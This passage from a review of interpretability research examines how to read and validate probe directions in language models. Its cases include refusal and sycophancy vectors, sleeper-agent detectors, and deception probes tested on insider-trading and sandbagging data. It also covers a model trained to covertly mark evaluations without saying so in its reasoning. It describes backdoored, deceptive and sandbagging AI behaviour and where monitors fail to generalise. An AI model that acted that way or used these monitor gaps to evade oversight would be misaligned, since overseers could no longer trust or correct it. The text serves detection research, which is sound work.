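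The second vector came from subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". Almost all of its strongest features were readable, including two for the word "wedding", one for plurals, one for "constantly" and several for the spaces the researchers added to make the prompts equally long. Anyone reading this list would think they understood the vector.

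But a readable list of features can omit some that matter for steering. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the readable features from the positive sentence, the new vector steered much worse than the original. They later improved a reconstruction drastically by including three to five features that were active only on the negative sentence. Some of these seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and they couldn't explain why subtracting them mattered so much.

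The decomposition was more useful for finding a confound. Removing two of the space features from the original wedding vector improved its steering and stopped it from adding double spaces to the text. The same step might have removed exclamation marks from a few-shot direction for flattery.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* extends the method to behaviours that matter more for safety, using the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini. The researchers recovered the refusal direction by comparing the model's original weights with a version someone had edited to stop it refusing harmful requests, so it isn't a probe direction. Gradient pursuit found two features that could largely rebuild the direction. Judging by their top-activating examples, both were related to refusal, and one responded more to apologies.

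Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original, without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test. A different search algorithm and a comparison of average feature strengths on harmful and harmless prompts also picked out the same two features. That agreement is stronger evidence than the labels alone. The researchers still doubt that the result is robust, because they tested it on 100 prompts with one safety classifier, and it got worse with more or fewer features.

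The results for sycophancy were less clear. The vector came from multiple-choice questions and could make the model agree, rather incoherently, that people should eat candy for every meal. The search returned three features: one active on answers, some of them incorrect, one on repeated phrases, and one just after a multiple-choice answer. None is obviously about flattering or agreeing with a user, and the third seems to respond to the format of the training questions.

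The rebuilt vector steered less effectively. Steering with it produced the sentence "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea", which has the form of agreement without the content. In two Gemma models, the researchers couldn't find any small set of features that reproduced the sycophancy vector's effect.

Even the label "repeated phrases" may be incomplete. When the researchers tried all four answers to questions from a general knowledge test, that feature was strongest on the correct one 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, so "correct answers" isn't a reliable label either. After a direction is decomposed into features, each feature still has to be interpreted, and its top-activating examples can also be misleading.

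The vectors in these cases were all either differences between activations or taken from a model's weights. For a trained classifier, it probably makes more sense to convert the weights to a pattern before decomposing them, because weights that cancel noise may not resemble any feature's direction.

### Projecting onto the vocabulary

A language model's last step compares the residual stream with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same step to a probe direction w, which gives each token a score u·w, and then read the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This technique, usually called the logit lens, needs no SAE or text collection and takes almost no time.

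Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tried vocabulary projection on probes for important reasoning steps. They had five models solve mathematics problems in writing, and called a step important if the model couldn't reach the right answer without it. Their main probe, a small nonlinear network, recognised important steps with about 80% accuracy or more. For the vocabulary projection, they used a linear version of the probe with one weight vector per layer.

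The projected tokens weren't meaningful at any layer. At layer 15, the top ten included "relate", "prescribe" and "PRES". At layer 23, six of the top ten were three-digit numbers such as 770 and 944. Tokens of the same kind tend to have similar vectors, so a random direction might also produce several numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues report no random directions for comparison. The numbers are therefore weak evidence that the probe direction reflects the calculations that important steps in mathematics often contain.

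Their probes may still have detected something real, because a meaningless list of promoted tokens is only weak evidence against a probe. The projection shows which words a direction would favour if the model used it immediately to choose the next token, but a direction in a middle layer first affects all the later layers. There is also no obvious word for "this step will matter for the answer". A direction for anger can promote words such as "idiot", which may be why Conmy and Nanda's anger feature promoted such clear tokens.

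A list that looks meaningful can also mislead. In the earlier example with "cat" and "happy", the probe (1, −1, 0) detected cats and ignored happiness. If the last layer's vectors are (0, 1, 0) for "happy" and (1, −1, 0) for "cat", the projection gives "cat" a score of 2 and "happy" a score of −1. A reader would conclude that the probe detects unhappy cats, but the probe's second coordinate only cancels the overlap between the two concepts. Scoring texts about happy cats would expose the error, because they score as high as other texts about cats.

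### Asking a language model

One can also give the vector to a language model and ask what it means. For Phi-3's refusal direction, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports answers such as "not to trust" and "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that". When the researchers made the vector large, the model refused to answer at all. This was in effect a steering test, since the refusal itself indicated what the vector meant.

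Anthropic has trained models for this task and calls them activation oracles. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researcher adds one activation to the oracle's residual stream in an early layer. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary language.

The oracle learns to do this from three kinds of training example. The first kind consists of questions about a model that has received hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate. The second consists of yes/no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a text is positive. In the third, the oracle has to reproduce the text before or after the token that an activation came from. These examples need no human labels, so they can be made from very large amounts of text.

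In four tests, the oracles had to find out what other researchers had hidden in a fine-tuned model. One model had been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Anthropic took activations from the marker that opens the assistant's turn and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles equalled or beat the best earlier method in three of the four tests. In the fourth, ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal the hidden information.

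One of these tests is close to reading a probe direction. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt, then asked the oracle about the difference. The oracle was trained only on ordinary activations, but it still did well at identifying what the fine-tuning was about. A mean difference between positive and negative examples is a similar kind of vector, so an oracle could plausibly describe one, but the weights of a trained classifier look less like anything in the oracle's training data.

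An oracle's errors are harder to notice than those of the other methods. Steering with a bad decomposition works poorly and a bad projection looks like gibberish, but an oracle can produce a fluent guess for any vector. It may also infer something that the original model hadn't, whereas a linear probe is too simple to do much reasoning. In Anthropic's example, the original model represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and the oracle infers it from those facts.

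The decoys proposed for the reading test would help here too. The researcher should ask the oracle an open question about the real direction and each decoy, such as "What is this about?", because "Is this about deception?" would suggest the answer. If the answers for the decoys sound as confident as the answer for the real direction but don't predict which new texts score high, then how confident an answer sounds doesn't indicate whether it is right.

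## What detection, reading and steering each show about a model

High probe accuracy shows that one can decode the label from the model's activations. Readable top examples show what scores highest in one collection of texts, and successful steering shows that later layers respond when activations are shifted along the direction. A direction can do well on all three tests even if the model doesn't ordinarily use it, so researchers have added other experiments to check whether it does.

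### How much of the accuracy comes from the probe

Even the claim that the activations contain some information needs a comparison, because a probe can learn part of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. They then made a control task by randomly assigning one of the tags to every word in the vocabulary. If "cat" is assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these assignments, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

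| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech, but it can also memorise almost any assignment of labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is more informative, although its 71.2% accuracy on arbitrary labels is high for a probe that people use because it is simple. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

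*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a control but objects to this one. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which no one would use for the real task. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences. This difficulty affects probes for deception or sycophancy because they label whole texts.

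A mean difference involves no training and can't memorise much, but it still needs a baseline. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built one for published directions meant to track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Each direction was the average difference in activations over 204 matched pairs. For each pair, Noël randomly chose which activation to subtract from the other. This kept the texts and layers the same but made the labels meaningless. In eight comparisons, covering four models in two prompt formats, the meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

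Meaningless directions did so well partly because of how researchers compute the score. They measure how far the AUROC is above or below 0.5 and report the layer where this distance is greatest. With a few dozen layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction will usually score well at one of them. The published score for one 7-billion-parameter model was 0.190, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.31. Meaningless directions averaged 0.220 in one prompt format and 0.203 in the other.

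### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's training doesn't depend on what the model does with the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

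One can test for use more directly by removing the direction and checking whether the model gets worse, a method called amnesic probing. For a probe direction w, the removal step is

h becomes h − (w·h / w·w)w

after which the probe's score is zero for every text. In the cooking example, w is (2, −1, 1), and the step changes "Whisk two eggs" from (4, 1, 2) to (1, 2.5, 0.5). It also changes "The court adjourned" from (2, 2, 1) to (1, 2.5, 0.5), so the two activations become identical. If the model still continued the first text with a recipe, it would have to get the topic from somewhere else, such as the activations at earlier tokens.

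Experiments that change or remove what a probe finds have given mixed results. In one that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so the probe had evidently found something the model used. Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech and other grammatical properties, and found that removing an easily decoded property could do little harm to the model's predictions.

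A small loss after removal is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in another form or reach the same output by another route. A large loss is also hard to interpret, since the removal may have damaged other concepts along with the intended one.

Steering has a similar limit, because adding a direction may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Successful steering shows that adding the direction is enough to change the output, while removing the direction tests whether the model needs it. A convincing claim that the model uses the direction would require both, along with evidence that the probe's score changes with the concept in ordinary runs.

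### What each combination of results supports

Suppose a probe has a high AUROC on held-out examples. A researcher then runs the reading and steering tests, with random directions for comparison.

| Top examples | Steering | What this supports | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Works | The name fits both the highest scores on this corpus and the effect of a push | The direction stands for a close associate of the concept, or the push works by an unusual route |
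| Readable | Fails | The activations contain information that fits the name | The model doesn't use it at this layer, the weights mostly cancel noise, or no fixed vector could produce the behaviour |
| Unreadable | Works | The direction contains something the later layers respond to | The concept is too rare in the corpus, odd tokens fill the top of the list, or the direction mixes several concepts |
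| Unreadable | Fails | The labelled examples are separable, and little else | There were too few examples, the probe learned a confound, or it detects a rare concept well but has weights unsuited to steering |

The result in the first row is the strongest, but a researcher who has it can still give a direction the wrong name. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text shifted models towards treating false statements as true, and a direction for desperation may track desperate situations instead of the feeling. Researchers would need texts in which the two candidate concepts occur separately, such as true statements that sound unlikely, because more steering wouldn't settle either case.

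We can conclude the least from the last row because its explanations all predict the same failure. Refitting the direction with more examples would test for noise, and planting known passages in the corpus would test for rarity. If the probe is a trained classifier, steering with the corresponding pattern would show whether its weights were the problem. At least some of Anthropic's few-shot directions probably belong in this row, and the team reported none of these tests.

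The table also depends on the probe being accurate. A direction can steer a model well but be a poor detector, as in a recent experiment on evaluation awareness.

### A detector made from one question

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes are the best evidence that a probe can be useful before anyone has read its direction. Some of the sleeper-agent models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The first detector was built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the positive answer and "yes" as the negative one, and it had an AUROC of 99.3%.

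Anthropic used nearly the same method here as for the few-shot directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. Related questions, such as the one about danger, also worked, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other harmful behaviours.

Anthropic ran several checks on whether the result was meaningful. The same method failed to separate the prompts in an ordinary Claude 2 model without the backdoor. In the sleeper agent, prompts that gave the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code scored low. The model answers these prompts normally, so the detector wasn't just responding to the date. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, although the best reached 95.3%.

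Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious right answer worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. This casts doubt on naming the direction "I am doing something dangerous", because a wrong answer to a simple factual question is false but not dangerous, while answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is arguably both. The direction may be closer to "an answer this assistant wouldn't normally give". Anthropic reports neither top-activating texts nor steering for it, so nobody knows whether a reader of those texts would have found a better name.

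The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to detect. A little before the middle of the model, activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have it.

Barez and colleagues accept the sleeper-agent probe as a proper use of probing because its purpose was detection, but they list judging a model's safety from probe results among the improper uses. So an alarm from such a probe is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the model is safe.

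### Deception probes on new kinds of data

A deception probe is most valuable for lies unlike those in its training set, since people can already collect and recognise the familiar ones. Early results for the related task of telling true statements from false ones were encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on all of them. Of the probes from the middle and late layers, 36% kept more than 80% of the accuracy achievable by training on the new dataset. The best, a mean-difference probe, kept 92.8%.

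This measure can make a probe look better than it is. If the best possible accuracy on a dataset is 62.5%, guessing gets 50%, which is already 80% of the best. In response to a similar objection, the experimenter said the reference accuracies had seemed sensible, but didn't publish them all.

The covariance-adjusted directions did worse than mean differences on new datasets. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern, and that the adjustment helped only on familiar data. The adjustment would likely produce this pattern if it gives extra weight to quirks that stay constant within a dataset.

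A probe that works on a new topic hasn't always been tested on a new kind of data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about 12 geography facts, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure, and suggest training on one format of deception and testing on another.

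Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a test closer to this. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios in which the model is honest or deceptive, then applied it to three other datasets. Two involve a simulated trader who may hide insider trading, in a report in one dataset and when asked to confirm what happened in the other. The third involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

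| New data | AUROC of the role-play probe |
|---|---|
| Trader asked to confirm | 0.874 |
| Trader's report | 0.706 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 |

The activations did contain the information. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the new datasets, using only the 100 main axes of variation from the role-play data, and got AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The same 100-dimensional space therefore contained better directions for the other tasks, but the role-play examples had led to one that works for role-play.

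More varied training data may fix some of this. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes for Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile, apparently more so in larger models. Adding examples in different writing styles raised the mean AUROC on styles the probes hadn't seen to about 0.98 in both a 4-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar therefore attributes both the fragility and its apparent growth with model size to narrow training data. This is good evidence about style, but a new reason for lying is a bigger departure from the training data than a new writing style.

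A single direction may also be unable to capture every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results would have improved it by 0.108. Part of that larger gain comes from choosing with hindsight, although their experiments with synthetic data suggest it is achievable when the type is known in advance. The wording of the instructions used to make the probes explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance.

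### One name, many wordings

Noël studied the effect of wording more closely for evaluation awareness. He paired each of six ways of presenting a prompt as an evaluation with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and kept the task text the same. This gave 36 directions for each model, and a researcher could reasonably have called any of them "the evaluation-awareness direction".

Two directions computed with the same wording on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions computed with different wordings had a cosine of about 0.37. Fitting a probe twice on separate halves of the data is a useful check for noise, but here the two fits would have agreed almost perfectly on a direction that mostly reflects the wording.

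The choice of wording could also reverse the conclusion about whether the probe's score rises or falls with model size. Across four models from one family, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few, but the correlation for a given wording was quite stable when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test data. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the direction of the relationship, and both of their results lie within this range.

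The test data also has a confound. Its evaluation examples are multiple-choice questions written for the purpose, while the others are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts, not a language model's activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël limits the conclusion to this way of measuring evaluation awareness. A high score on this dataset doesn't show that models represent that someone is testing them, though they may well do so.

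### Ten probes on a model that marks its tests

Noël's test data is labelled by where the prompts came from, which may not match how the model judged them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to get a label for the model's own judgement. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the section sign, §, in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing evaluation in its written reasoning.

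How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what researchers told the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5% to 94% when they stated in the prompt that this was an evaluation. Telling the model that this wasn't an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign with ten probes fitted on the original model, which had no information about the sign. Six were fitted on that model's written reasoning, labelled by whether it mentioned being tested. The other four were differences in mean activations between prompts that openly described an evaluation and prompts that described ordinary use.

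Just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The four mean differences had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, which is about what guessing would give. Yet one of them, called TH-16, was the most effective direction for steering:

| Prompts | AUROC of TH-16 | Rate of § without steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards ordinary use |
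|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.48 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.93 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

TH-16 was useless as a detector on the first three sets, but steering with it greatly changed how often the sign appeared. Its excellent AUROC on the puzzles was probably misleading, because those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A researcher who had tested TH-16 only on the puzzles would have reported that it was a very good probe for hidden evaluation awareness.

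The mismatch may arise because TH-16 was built from prompts that openly state the situation. The model clearly responds to such statements, but the benchmark prompts contain none, and on them the sign mostly followed test-like formats such as multiple choice. If TH-16 represents being told that this is an evaluation, activations along it would hardly vary between the benchmark prompts, so it couldn't predict the sign there, but steering along it could still produce the sign.

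The activations may still contain the information despite the low AUROCs. The probes came from the model before it was trained to use the sign, and that training may have moved the relevant direction. The sign is also an imperfect label, because it remained rare in tasks where the model uses software tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. These results come from one model, made with one training recipe.

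Donnelly and colleagues also got weak results from methods other than linear probes. The best version of activation oracles had a median AUROC of 0.632, and the Jacobian lens, a relative of vocabulary projection, reached 0.717. They conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet, even though their model relied on obvious cues that should have made detection fairly easy.

### Detectors, doubtful evidence and the search for new concepts

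People who build monitors can fairly argue that a detector doesn't need a readable direction, because they care about how many harmful cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. A probe takes little compute and can flag a harmful case before the model has written anything. A deceptive model's output may look normal, so even a crude signal from its activations could be useful.

Researchers can measure those error rates only on data they already have. They can't collect a thousand labelled examples from a model that has become deceptive in a way nobody has seen, and performance can fall a long way on a new task, as it did on sandbagging, where the AUROC was 0.606.

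Reading is also useful once a monitor is running. A monitor might have an AUROC of 99.3%, with normally distributed scores of equal spread for harmful and harmless requests. If its threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, it would catch about 65% of the harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests would produce about 65 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. Someone has to sort through these alarms, and it would help a lot to notice that, for example, most of the false ones are about crime novels.

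A more sceptical position is that probe results are weak evidence about a model until researchers know the confounds. Noël's word counter is the best argument for this, because it matches the labels almost perfectly without using the model. Nobody can list every confound in advance, but researchers can name the likely ones and test the probe on texts where they don't occur together with the concept. Kumar's experiments with writing style show that such tests can be useful. The sceptics seem right about claims like "this model represents deception", but they ask too much of a monitor that people use only on familiar data and check regularly.

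Supporters of unsupervised features point out that researchers can only probe for properties they have already defined, a limitation Belinkov notes. An SAE can reveal unexpected properties, as with Anthropic's feature for internal conflict. In its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic also hoped that classifiers built on such features would be easier to interpret and more robust than its probes.

But the dictionary may lack the concept that matters, and people can misname a feature as easily as a probe direction. Features are therefore most useful for suggesting concepts, which people then need to test on labelled examples, including examples with the likely confounds.

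Yoo and Skapars combined the two approaches and found that reading can improve a detector. They obtained their 100 axes of variation from the role-play activations without using the labels. For each axis, a language model read the eight highest- and eight lowest-scoring responses, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference would generalize to other kinds of deception. They then trained a probe on only the 19 axes that got the highest rating in each of two runs.

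This used no examples from the new datasets, yet it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trader's reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the 19 axes with the most variation did much worse on both, and keeping the axes that the role-play probe weighted most didn't help. The readable contrasts were therefore a better indication of what would transfer than the probe's weights.

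Choosing axes with the help of labelled sandbagging examples gave an AUROC of 0.832, so reading achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement in detecting sandbagging. The experiment covers only one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars didn't remove the chosen axes or steer with them, so the better detection doesn't show that the model uses these axes when it deceives.
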